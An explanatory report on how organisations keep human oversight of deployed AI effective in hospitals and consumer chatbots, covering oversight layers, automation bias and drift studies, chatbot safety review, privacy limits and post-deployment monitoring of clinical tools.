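# Organisational controls that keep human oversight of deployed AI effective in clinical and consumer settings

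## What human oversight of a deployed AI system is and why it weakens

Human oversight of an AI system means that assigned people monitor the system and can intervene to reduce harm. Hospitals rely on it when software helps clinicians read scans or predict which patients will deteriorate. Companies promise it when they offer chatbots and other AI products to the public, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for systems the Act classes as high-risk. Researchers have found in many studies, much of this work older than present-day AI, that people monitor automated systems less well than their organisations assume, and tend to get worse at it the longer a system runs without trouble.

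The provider of an AI system builds or supplies it, and the deployer puts it to use; one company can be both. A reviewer is a person, such as a clinician, content moderator or auditor, whose job includes checking the system's outputs or conversations. In a clinical setting, a health professional or health organisation is responsible for the care that involves the AI. In a consumer setting, members of the public use the system without a professional responsible for them individually, and one company may serve millions of people.

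### Monitoring, intervention and the three layers

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) expanded this definition in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, after a 2025 research seminar spanning computer science, psychology, law and other disciplines. In their version, oversight is deliberate, meaning that an organisation has to name the people who do it, train them and give them a place in its structure, so a colleague who happens to notice an error does not count. They consider oversight effective to the extent that it makes harm from the system less likely or less severe.

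The paper's running example is an AI tool that looks for bleeding on CT scans of the head. The tool highlights suspect regions on each scan, estimates the probability of haemorrhage and can move the scan up the radiologist's worklist. The radiologist then reads the images and signs the report. Monitoring means comparing the highlighted regions and the estimated probability with the images themselves, earlier scans and the patient's clinical history. Intervention means acting on a mismatch, for example by overruling the tool, asking a colleague for a second reading or alerting the neurosurgeons. Errors can hurt patients because a missed bleed delays treatment and a false alarm can lead to unnecessary treatment.

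Both activities can fail for ordinary reasons. A reviewer can act on a warning sign only if it appears on the screen and the reviewer notices and correctly interprets it. If a technical fault keeps a scan from reaching the AI server, for instance, no flag appears, and a hurried radiologist may mistake the missing flag for a clear result. A reviewer who notices a problem also needs the authority, skill and time to act on it.

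A radiologist who reads one scan at a time cannot see everything that might go wrong, so Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers. Real-time oversight covers single outputs, systemic oversight covers patterns over time, and compliance oversight covers rules and contracts. The table lists who works in each layer in the head CT example.

| Layer | What people watch, and when | Who does it | What they can do |
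|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Single outputs, continuously during clinical work | Radiologists reporting the scans | Override an output (reject or change it), seek a second opinion, escalate an urgent finding |
| Systemic | Alert rates, clusters of overrides and incident reports, weekly or monthly and after incidents or updates | Senior radiologists, heads of the imaging service, clinical safety and quality teams, system designers | Recalibrate or retrain the model, change local protocols, restrict or suspend use |
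| Compliance | Audit findings, reports of harm and departures from approved use, at periodic audits and after serious incidents | Compliance officers, regulators, accreditation bodies | Require retraining, restrict deployment, withdraw approval |

The layers depend on one another for information. A radiologist who overrules five false alarms in a week has protected five patients, but only staff in the systemic layer can retrain or suspend the tool, and they will not learn of the problem unless someone reports or logs the overrides. Dividing oversight among several people also creates a risk that none of them will take responsibility. Gaube and colleagues identified this risk with two formally designated overseers when they applied the same scheme to an AI system that scores job interviews.

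How much oversight each layer has to provide depends on when people get involved. In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, a person checks each output before it takes effect, as the radiologist does before signing a report. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses the term more loosely, to include people who merely give feedback or label data. In a human-on-the-loop arrangement, the system acts by itself while people watch overall results and review selected cases. Automated insulin delivery, another case from Gaube and colleagues, combines the two. The device adjusts background insulin by itself, often while the user sleeps, and clinicians review the accumulated data about once a quarter, but the user has to start each mealtime dose. A chatbot that replies to the public within seconds leaves no time for a person to check each answer, so company staff oversee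 it mostly on-the-loop.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Filling the posts in the table is not enough to make oversight work. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that a person oversees a system effectively only if four conditions hold together. To avert a risk, the person must have an action available that would avert it ("causal power"), know that the risk is there and which action would help ("epistemic access"), be able to carry the action through ("self-control"), and have fitting intentions, meaning that they want to avert the risk. Any of these conditions can be missing even when a person is formally in charge. Some of the clearest cases come from public administration, including several in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS).

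**Power to intervene.** Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers had the authority to override the category, but managers in some offices discouraged or prohibited overrides for fear of scrutiny from their superiors. *AI in Long-Term Care*, a framework for the use of AI in care homes and similar services, lists the same defect as "responsibility without authority".

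**Access to relevant information.** Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which alerts staff to patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An outside evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays later found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false, as recounted in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026). Clinicians were responsible for all of these patients, but they saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not judge how the model performed across the hospital.

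**Agency to act.** The EDPS describes the death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, whom a self-driving Uber car hit in March 2018. The safety driver responsible for overseeing the car was watching a television show on a phone. Sterz and colleagues count the ability to stay attentive as part of self-control, but they point out that a monitoring job can be so dull that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering, in which case the fault lies partly in the job. The EDPS defines agency more broadly to include freedom from fear, since operators who expect trouble for overriding a system may let a bad output stand.

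**Fitting intentions.** Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices where the two differed. Employees were formally responsible for validating the notices, but many passed them on without proper review because management set targets for the number of notices and gave less weight to their accuracy.

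Sterz and colleagues also claim that power, information and self-control together make a person morally responsible for an outcome. If that is right, an organisation cannot make a reviewer answerable for an AI system's errors simply by naming the reviewer in a procedure; it must also provide those conditions. Their account is conceptual, and they deliberately leave terms such as "sufficient" knowledge open because a factory robot and a university admissions tool require different amounts. The account works better as a checklist than as a measure of how good a given arrangement is.

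### Why oversight weakens after launch

A reviewer can meet all four conditions when a system goes live and fall short of them a year later. *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, gives the classic explanation. An organisation installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. The operator cannot verify in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," Bainbridge concluded, in a passage that the EDPS quotes. Mitchell and colleagues stress a related irony from the same paper, that the more the automation does, the less skill and awareness of the situation the operator keeps for when intervention matters.

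"Impossible" is too strong for some AI systems. A radiologist can read a head CT without any software and so can check the tool's result on one scan, although a full check uses up the time the tool was meant to save. Bainbridge's argument applies more strongly where the system handles more cases, or faster ones, than a person could work through. In both situations, three things tend to go wrong after launch: attention falls, people defer to the system, and the system itself changes.

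**Attention falls when errors are rare.** People watching for a signal miss a larger share of its occurrences as it becomes rarer and as the watch goes on. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), which tests language models for a comparable effect, describes this decline in vigilance as well documented in humans. A version of it occurs in radiology screening. In Diagnostic Imaging (2025), Jeremy Wolfe of Harvard Medical School said that about 0.4% of people in a North American screening population have the disease, and that readers miss a larger share of cases as prevalence falls.

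The errors of a good AI system are also rare targets. If a system errs once in 500 outputs and a reviewer checks 50 outputs a day, the reviewer will encounter an error every ten working days on average, without warning. Improving the system makes the wait longer. It is reasonable to infer that vigilance declines here as it does in other kinds of monitoring, but the experiments with clinicians described below do not measure the effect of rarity, because they all contained far more errors than a deployed system should make.

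Sterz and colleagues note that when a system is reliable, it is rational for people to turn to other tasks, but if nothing bad happens for some time, the habit can become what psychologists have called "learned carelessness". In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on a person's behalf) similarly described adjusting their checking to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Some accounts suggested that people could become mindless without noticing at the time.

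AI agents also ask their users to approve one step after another, and Mitchell and colleagues describe the resulting "approval fatigue", in which users stop looking closely at what they approve. This matters in consumer settings, where the user may be the only person who sees an output before it has an effect. The evidence from consumer settings is still mostly users' self-reports, while measurements of how many errors people miss come from medicine.

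**People defer to the system.** Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough scrutiny, even when other evidence contradicts it. It can affect even a reviewer who is paying close attention. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast-imaging findings. Beside each mammogram they saw a category that they believed an AI system had suggested, but that the researchers had chosen. The suggested category was correct for all of the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40 (RSNA, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, 2023).

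The wrong suggestions lowered accuracy at every level of experience. Sánchez reports that inexperienced readers chose the correct category in 79.7% of cases when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced readers. The drop cannot be explained by wrong suggestions being rare, because nearly a third of the suggestions in the main set were wrong. We can infer little from the size of the drop about routine screening, where a product with that error rate would not stay in use for long. The readings also had no consequences for patients, and the very experienced group had only five members.

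*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment that used a commercial AI product and real errors. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases unaided and, six weeks later, read them again with AI prompts while a camera tracked their eyes. On the 14 cancers that the AI had failed to mark, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI, and their eyes settled on these images slightly less often. On the 14 cases where the AI marked something harmless, readers did better with it than without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area unaided but only two did with the AI, although the tool displayed three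 prompts. Missing prompts may therefore be more dangerous than false ones, at least for experienced readers. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately filled the test set with AI errors.

Experience may protect people from being misled by AI errors better in some tasks than in others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries on brain scans. When the AI raised a false alarm, the share of scans rated as unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63.3% among very experienced readers.

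These results do not show that AI makes clinicians worse overall. Sánchez points out that a large randomised trial found more cancers in breast screening with AI support, while the evidence of harm comes from smaller or weaker studies. Average performance can rise because the system is usually right, even as reviewers become less likely to notice the errors that oversight exists to catch.

**The system drifts.** Drift is a change in a system's performance after launch, caused by changes in patients, users, data, practice or the model. Gaube and colleagues list differences between scanners, protocols and patient populations among the conditions that can degrade a head CT tool, so the tool may perform worse after a hospital buys a new scanner, even if the software stays the same. *AI in Long-Term Care* adds changes in staffing, documentation and workflow. Drift makes a reviewer's experience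 of the system misleading, because months of good results have built trust that its current performance no longer justifies.

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that simulated such a decline over a short period. Its 48 participants, 18 final-year medical students and 30 physicians, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with AI help. The researchers told them that the AI had reached 96% accuracy in validation. In the experiment, its accuracy was 90% for the first ten recordings, 60% for the next ten, 50% for the ten after that and zero for the last ten. The participants' accuracy with AI help fell from 81% to 58%. Half had to give an answer before seeing the AI's. This did not help overall, but their initial answers showed that their unaided accuracy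 held steady throughout. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards, unprompted, that the system had become less reliable. When asked directly, 37.5% said they had noticed changes.

In the last ten recordings, there were two possible answers and the AI was always wrong, so every correct answer was an override. Participants must have rejected the AI's output more than half the time, yet most did not report that it had become unreliable. People seem able to correct individual errors without recognising that the system is failing. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI, since confidence in their own answers fell faster than trust in the system. Real drift is usually slower than a collapse over 40 recordings, and clinicians on a ward have more information but also more distractions.

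Schlicker and colleagues conclude that hospitals and developers may be better placed than a treating physician to detect such failures, because they can track results at scale. An organisation can choose which cases a person reviews and monitor the deployed system to detect drift. It can write protocols for approval, override and escalation (passing a case to someone with more expertise or authority under a stated rule). It can train reviewers, protect their skills, and check that they stay attentive and feel free to disagree. It can also review its own compliance and bring in outside experts. Which of these controls will work depends on who is there to watch the system and who has the power to intervene, and both differ greatly between a hospital department and a company with millions of users.

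## Who can watch and who can intervene in clinical and consumer settings

In a hospital, the person who notices an AI system's mistake can often correct it for that patient. A nurse who distrusts a tool's advice can phone the patient, and a radiologist who distrusts a flag can ask for another scan. In a consumer service, the people who can see a problem tend not to be the ones who can correct it. Company staff can read a worrying conversation but cannot examine the user, and the user's family could help but usually do not know about the conversation. The table compares a typical hospital tool with a general-purpose chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT.

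| Point of comparison | Hospital tool | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Who the reviewer is | The clinician treating the patient, and colleagues who watch overall results | Company staff for the conversations that automated systems flag, and the user for all the others |
| Whether the user is known | Yes, as a patient with a medical record | Only through the account and what the user types, uploads or connects |
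| Who owes a duty of care | The clinician and the health organisation | No professional owes one to the individual user, and the company's legal duties vary |
| What the reviewer may see | The output, the record, test results and the patient | The flagged conversation and related account activity, under restricted access |
| What the reviewer can do | Reject the output, examine or call the patient, change treatment, escalate | Close the account, alert a parent or chosen contact, or tell the police if other people are in danger |
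| How many cases arise | As many as a department can treat | Health questions from hundreds of millions of people a week |

The duty of care in the third row gives clinicians a reason to check an AI system's output. *How to Establish Oversight for Clinician-Facing Mental Health AI Tools*, a guide from a psychiatric publisher, states that AI can inform care but cannot be responsible for it, so clinicians remain accountable for the decisions they make with its help. They can check the output against the medical record.

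OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated systems that scan ChatGPT for signs of planned violence and other breaches of its rules. Trained staff then assess each flagged account or conversation, using the surrounding messages and patterns of behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, refer it for deeper investigation or ban the user, and OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. These staff look for danger and rule-breaking rather than checking whether medical answers are correct.

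Reviewers also have to judge a person from text. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the account of the person who later carried out the attack at Tumbler Ridge in Canada. Staff reviewed the account and banned it, but OpenAI told a Canadian minister in a letter that they had not seen the "credible and imminent planning" that would have justified a referral to the police. The reviewers had noticed a problem and used the power they had, but closing an account ends a person's access to the chatbot without changing their intentions.

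### One request in two settings

In an invented case, a 52-year-old man reports tightness in his chest and, two weeks later, says he has been feeling low. Real services differ in their details.

He first writes through his hospital's patient app, where an AI tool rates the urgency of each message and drafts a reply for a nurse to approve. If the tool rates the chest pain as routine, the nurse can notice the error, because the message and the man's history of high blood pressure are on the same screen. The nurse can then phone him or send an ambulance. But a low rating may put the message near the bottom of the list, so the nurse may not see it until later. A nurse in a hurry may also accept the rating, as the experiments on automation bias suggest. After that, the error can be caught only if the man gets worse and calls, or if a doctor later reads the record.

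When a patient who earlier reported chest pain reports low mood, the tool may treat the second message as an unrelated request. A nurse or family doctor who sees both messages can ask whether fear about his heart is keeping him awake, ask about suicidal thoughts and arrange an appointment. Some weeks later, staff who compare the tool's ratings with patients' outcomes may find that it generally underrates chest pain.

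Now suppose he types the same words into a general chatbot, which replies within seconds. If it wrongly suggests indigestion, only he can notice the error, and he asked because he did not know the answer. The suggestion breaks no usage rule, so it would probably never reach a company reviewer, and the company is unlikely to learn what happened to him.

A reviewer might learn of his low mood, depending on how he describes it. If he writes about harming himself, the chatbot should direct him to a crisis line. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) also describes a feature that lets an adult nominate someone for the company to alert. Automated monitoring flags the conversation, and a small team of trained people reviews it, ideally in under an hour. If the team thinks the danger is serious and he has nominated a contact, that person receives a short notice.

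A user who says only that he feels flat and sleeps badly may give a company's monitoring staff nothing to flag, even if he comes back every night for two months and gradually stops talking to his friends. Williams, Zannone and Mateen (2026) argue in *Alignment Plausibility* that company monitoring concentrates on acute crises and would miss slower harms, such as growing dependence or the gradual reinforcement of distorted beliefs, because no single message or conversation contains them. They contrast this with human therapy, where a supervisor regularly discusses the therapist's work with them and can notice a case going wrong over time.

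### The cost of reading everything

An obvious remedy is to have someone read every conversation. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) reports 352,649 conversations over ten months with an AI coach that therapy clients use between sessions. It does not report how long a conversation takes to read, so the estimate of reading time below assumes five minutes each.

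352,649 conversations × 5 minutes = 1,763,245 minutes, or about 29,400 hours

29,400 hours ÷ 1,600 working hours a year = about 18 working years

The company would have needed about 22 full-time staff to keep up over the ten months. The total would fall to about seven working years at two minutes a conversation and rise to about 37 at ten minutes.

That is expensive, but the reading could be divided so that each therapist reads only their own clients' conversations. The company, Grow Therapy, works with more than 25,000 clinicians, and over half of them have at least one client who uses the coach. If 12,500 therapists shared the reading equally, each would spend about 14 minutes a month on it. Real caseloads are less even, and someone would have to pay for the time. Still, the hours alone do not rule out full review where every user already has a therapist. Scult and colleagues mainly object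 that a clinician who reads hundreds of mostly harmless conversations may well miss one that needs a response.

A general chatbot handles too many health conversations for people to read them all. More than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). If each of them had one five-minute conversation a week, reading them all would take 25 million hours a week, or roughly 800,000 full-time reviewers. Most of that reading would also happen after the user had acted on the answer, unless the company delayed each reply for review and lost the speed that draws people to chatbots.

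### The privacy limit on review

Privacy is a reason not to employ all those reviewers, even if a company could afford them. They would be strangers reading about people's illnesses, marriages and drinking, and nearly all of what they read would contain no danger. In *Millions use chatbots for mental health. Accountability can't wait* (Whyte), the chief executive of the American Medical Association warns that many users treat these conversations as confidential when they often are not. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in a podcast interview quoted by Dazed that the law protects what people tell a doctor, lawyer or therapist, but that there is no settled equivalent for what they tell ChatGPT. OpenAI encrypts conversations in transit and in storage, which protects them from outsiders, but the company can still read them.

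Staff who read consumer chats raise a different privacy concern from clinicians who read intimate records. Patients expect their clinicians to read this information, and clinicians are bound by confidentiality and use what they learn to treat the patient. A consumer may have chosen a chatbot to avoid telling anyone. In a poll of US adults by KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, 36% of those who used AI for health information said a major reason was that they felt more comfortable looking things up privately. If these people knew that staff read everything, some would probably say less or stop asking, and they might include people whom a reviewer would most want to find.

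Companies therefore restrict who reads conversations and what they share. The notice to a trusted contact gives only the general reason, that self-harm came up in a worrying way, and includes no transcript. Parents who link their account to a teenager's cannot read the teenager's conversations, but OpenAI may notify them of signs of acute distress. The CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* reports that OpenAI said in 2025 that it did not automatically refer self-harm cases to the police, for privacy reasons.

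These limits are defensible, but they mean that the reviewer who knows what the user wrote cannot visit, while the mother or friend who can visit has to work out from a two-line message how worried to be. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, one person has the knowledge and another has the power to act, whereas a treating clinician normally has both.

### The user as the only checker

In KFF's February and March 2026 poll, 32% of US adults said they had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. The figure was 29% for physical health and 16% for mental health, though 28% of adults under 30 had used it for mental health. In a second poll, in May, KFF (2026) found that 29% used AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reported that more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages worldwide, or billions a week,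 were about health care.

Adolescents use chatbots for emotional support too. HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 Young People Turn to AI Chatbots for Mental Health Advice* reports that 19.2% turn to them when they feel sad, nervous or stressed, and that most do not tell their parents. Powell (2026), in *AI use surging for mental health help among young people*, reports a survey researcher's view that chatbots may help make up for the shortage of clinicians if their advice is sound. Usually only the user is present to judge that advice.

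Among people who had used AI for physical health, 58% told KFF that they later followed up with a doctor or other provider. Among those who had used it for mental health, 42% said they followed up with a mental health professional, though this figure is based on only 234 people and has a margin of error of plus or minus eight percentage points. The figures don't measure whether the professional saw the chatbot's answer. Many questions also don't need an appointment.

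Unlike a company reviewer, the user can ignore the answer and go to a hospital, but often lacks the knowledge to recognise a bad answer. In KFF's May poll, 44% of adults said they were not confident they could tell true from false health information from a chatbot. OpenAI encourages people to verify important information and discuss medical decisions with their healthcare provider, but this advice is hard to follow for someone who has no provider. In the March poll, about one in five AI health users, and 38% of those under 30, said a major reason for asking AI was that they had no provider or could not get an appointment. The people with the least access to a second opinion may therefore rely most on their own judgement.

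### Over-the-counter treatment, friend or information service

How much this lack of supervision matters depends partly on whether one sees a chatbot as providing therapy. If it does, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, a human in the loop would be a licensed clinician who prescribes it, monitors whether it works and deals with any harm. Using it without a clinician would then resemble taking an over-the-counter treatment.

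No professional watches a customer take a medicine bought off the shelf, so the safeguards are evidence for its claims, a limited list of uses, warnings on the packet and a system for collecting reports of harm. If chatbots were treated the same way, people could use them alone, but the provider would have to show beforehand that the product is safe for unsupervised use and keep checking afterwards. Australia's medicines regulator has moved in this direction. According to Williams and colleagues, it holds that a general-purpose AI system used for a medical purpose may count as a medical device, so developers must either prevent such use or show that it is safe.

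In November 2025, advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) discussed a hypothetical AI therapy device for adults with major depression, and what would change as clinicians became less involved. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), the committee wanted a clinician who prescribed the device to evaluate the patient first and agree a plan in case symptoms got worse. It also discussed giving the prescriber information about how the patient used the device. The FDA then asked about an over-the-counter version, and after that about one that would diagnose depression by itself. Members were more comfortable with unsupervised use for mild symptoms, and RAPS reports that they were hesitant about higher-risk patients using the device without a clinician. In effect, they were looking for something to replace each check the clinician had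 performed. They suggested a built-in way to confirm that the user had a diagnosed depressive disorder, and trials to test whether an autonomous device did as well as one with human involvement.

The analogy with over-the-counter medicine is useful but strained. A chatbot composes a new answer each time, unlike tablets that all contain the same dose, and its provider can change the model overnight. Its user can also move from a cough to chest pain to despair in one conversation, while someone who buys cough syrup is unlikely to use it for chest pain. Warnings may not help much, because patients who avoid therapy are unlikely to heed them, as Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, told the FDA's advisory committee (*Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary*, 2025).

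On the rival view, a chatbot is more like a friend or companion. Nobody appoints a supervisor for conversations between friends, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences accepts that the need for oversight might then be much smaller, though it still worries about children and people with severe mental illness. A provider who took this view would tell users clearly that they are talking to a machine, protect minors and respond to crises, but would otherwise leave conversations alone. Unlike a chatbot, however, a friend can notice that someone has stopped answering the phone, and has no commercial interest in keeping the conversation going. Williams and colleagues think this commercial incentive works against good psychological support.

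OpenAI presents its health features as closer to an information service that supports professional care without replacing it. Under this approach, most oversight happens before release. Physicians write realistic test scenarios, define what a good response should contain and try out the product. After release, users judge individual answers for themselves. This division of labour is reasonable for explaining a medical term. It is less convincing when ChatGPT draws on a user's own medications and laboratory results, which it can now do with permission, because the answer starts to look like personal advice.

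People use the same chatbot in all of these ways. In KFF's March poll, 11% of adults had used AI to look up mental health symptoms or conditions, 11% to get advice or coping skills and 9% to talk through personal concerns as they would with a companion. A provider therefore cannot determine how much oversight its product needs by choosing a label for it. The psychiatrist Daniel Barron, responding to the Academy's question about humans in the loop, proposes setting oversight task by task, with little for standard information about sleep and a great deal for a definitive diagnosis. This seems the most workable approach, although a general chatbot would first have to detect which task a user wants it to do.

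Other respondents disagreed about whether a human must always be involved. The psychiatrist and anthropologist Arthur Kleinman thinks so, because no one has yet shown from real outcomes that AI is safe and effective in mental health care. The law professor Hank Greely would require a human for now, but would drop the requirement wherever AI's promoters could show that AI alone does at least as well. The psychologist Robert Levenson adds that AI should be compared with human therapists, who also miss suicidal patients. Kleinman and Greely may disagree less than they appear to, since both would look to evidence about outcomes, which is still limited.

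### Products between the settings

Some products, such as wellness apps, do not fit either column of the table. These apps offer help with stress, sleep or relationships without claiming to treat an illness, but many people use them as mental health care. One example is Ash, a consumer app built for psychological support. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) describes how Ash handles suicide risk with two layers of software. The conversational model has its own way of responding, and a separate automated guardrail, trained on real conversations, provides a second check. A message can therefore be checked a second time without a person reviewing it.

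A psychologist from the company behind Ash told the FDA committee that such apps can remain in the low-risk category under existing guidance. The psychologist added that Ash repeatedly tells users that it cannot diagnose them and that they must use it alongside professional care. Zuckerman rejected the distinction between wellness tools and medical devices because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. Her objection matters for oversight whatever the legal category, since an app designed for everyday stress may have nobody on duty when a user goes into crisis.

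Oversight of tools offered between therapy sessions is closer to that in clinical settings, where the same person can both watch and intervene. With Grow Therapy's coach, the treating therapist can read a client's conversations, receives safety alerts and can switch the tool off. The coach's safety model also checks for signs of a medical emergency, so a client with chest pain has a better chance of getting help than with a system that screens only for self-harm, although the therapist may be asleep when the alert arrives.

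The same developer can supply both clinical and consumer settings. OpenAI sells a version of ChatGPT for health organisations, described in *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*, and also offers a chatbot to the public. A hospital that adopts the healthcare version can assign a clinician to check its answers, but a person using the public chatbot at home cannot.

Companies can also add a professional to a consumer product. Gray Sky AI's app brings in a licensed counsellor when a conversation raises concerns such as possible abuse or risk of harm. A member of the FDA committee asked Gray Sky AI's chief executive, Chase Chick, how regulators could stop companies from meeting a human-in-the-loop requirement with too few staff. Chick replied that the rules would have to require enough licensed professionals for the number of users, and hold those professionals accountable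 if they could not keep up.

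## Monitoring a deployed system and acting on the results

Reviewers see one case at a time, so to tell whether its AI system is getting worse, an organisation has to collect results from many cases and compare them with what it expected. It also has to give someone the authority to change or stop the system when the results fall short.

*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Stanford Health Care monitors its AI tools. Staff check each tool's system integrity (whether the software is running and changes to other hospital computer systems have not disrupted it), performance (whether its outputs stay accurate as data and medical practice change) and impact (whether it still benefits patients and clinicians). A tool can pass one check and fail another. For example, its alerts may be accurate but do no good because clinicians have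 stopped reading them. Each tool has a monitoring plan that specifies the measures, when staff review them, who must act when a measure changes and what that person should do.

The invented hospital tool above, which rates the urgency of patients' messages for a nurse, can show how such a plan works. Its figures below are also invented.

### Setting a baseline on local data

A baseline is the tool's performance on the hospital's own patients, measured before staff rely on it. The provider's test results are a poor substitute. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review that found marked differences in performance between hospitals, even for widely used systems.

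A hospital can set its baseline with a silent trial, in which the tool processes real cases as they arrive but clinicians do not see its outputs. Kwong and colleagues ran such a trial of a model for children with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney, and found that the model performed markedly worse than in earlier tests. A second review by El Arab's team, *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), describes the trial.

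For the message tool, the hospital could ask experienced nurses to judge the urgency of a random sample of messages without seeing the tool's ratings. If they disagreed with the tool on 8% of the messages, the hospital would record 8% as the baseline error rate, along with the software version, the patients included and the cut-off between urgent and routine. Without that record, the hospital could not tell whether a later error rate of 10% was a deterioration.

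Hospitals do not always complete this step. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* retrospectively applied a readiness checklist to two AI deployments. Information governance and procurement were relatively complete at launch, but local validation, staff readiness and the rules for monitoring and stopping were less complete. Two deployments are too few to show how common this gap is, but a 2023 American Hospital Association survey gives some idea. According to the University of Minnesota, whose researchers analysed answers from 2,425 US hospitals, about 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated a model for accuracy and 44% for bias. Healthcare Innovation specifies that these evaluations used data from the hospital's own health system, and that 79% of the hospitals with models got them from their electronic records supplier. Hospitals with more money and technical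 expertise were more likely to evaluate their models.

In the association's 2024 survey, 82% of hospitals with predictive AI said they evaluated at least some models for accuracy, 74% for bias, and 79% said they evaluated or monitored models after launch. Only 58% did this post-launch work for all or most of their models. The 2023 figure for accuracy was 80% by the same count. The 61% figure for that year comes from a narrower count, so it is not comparable with the 82%. All these figures are self-reported, and they do not measure the quality of the checks.

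Providers also leave gaps in monitoring. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after launch.

### Choosing what to measure

An overall error rate combines mistakes with very different consequences. If the message tool rates a cough as urgent, a nurse loses a few minutes, but if it rates a heart attack as routine, the patient may wait for hours. The hospital therefore needs to count overrated and underrated messages separately, since a fall in minor errors could otherwise hide a rise in dangerous ones.

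Tools that produce probabilities also need checks on calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match actual outcomes. If a well-calibrated model gives a group of patients a 20% risk, about 20 in 100 of them have the event. Calibration can fail while the model still ranks patients correctly. If a model begins to halve everyone's risk, the highest-risk patient still ranks first, but a patient whose true risk is 30% now scores 15% and falls below a treatment threshold of 20%. Chi and colleagues, one of the teams in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, found that calibration could deteriorate while a model's ability to separate high-risk from low-risk patients stayed fairly stable.

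According to *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a system may stay accurate overall while it deteriorates in a specific hospital, device generation or patient group. To detect this, monitoring staff can break the results down by age, sex, language, site and scanner, but each group then contains fewer cases, which makes real changes harder to distinguish from chance.

Alert burden is the work that a tool's alerts create for the people who receive them. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* (Ngwu, 2026) discusses a tool that looks for signs of a weak heart on an electrocardiogram, which doctors can then confirm with an ultrasound scan (an echocardiogram). One useful measure of its alert burden is the number of echocardiograms per confirmed case, which depends on how common the disease is. Suppose the tool detects 85% of weak hearts and wrongly flags 10% of healthy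 ones. In a specialist clinic where 10% of patients have the condition, it would flag 175 of every 1,000 patients and 85 of them would have it, so doctors would order about two scans per confirmed case. In general practice, where perhaps 2% have it, the same tool with the same detection and false-alarm rates would flag 115 of every 1,000 patients and only 17 would have it, so doctors would order nearly seven scans per confirmed case.

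Reports from users can reveal faults that no one thought to measure. Clinicians, for example, may be the first to notice that a result arrives too late to help. Cook and colleagues, also in El Arab's review, monitored radiology tools by combining user feedback with data on how often staff used each tool, whether scans reached it and whether it failed technically. *IMPACC Monitoring* describes a modest way to begin, used at the University of California, San Francisco. Staff there reviewed measures from published studies and used a quick consensus process to choose a feasible first set, which they piloted on an AI scribe. They gave priority to safety, equity and the effect on clinicians' work.

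### When true outcomes arrive late or never

Most of these measures require someone to know the right answer. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen et al., 2024) notes that direct monitoring of clinical performance can be difficult for this reason. A cancer that a screening tool misses may be discovered years later. A patient wrongly reassured by the message tool may go to another hospital that does not share its records.

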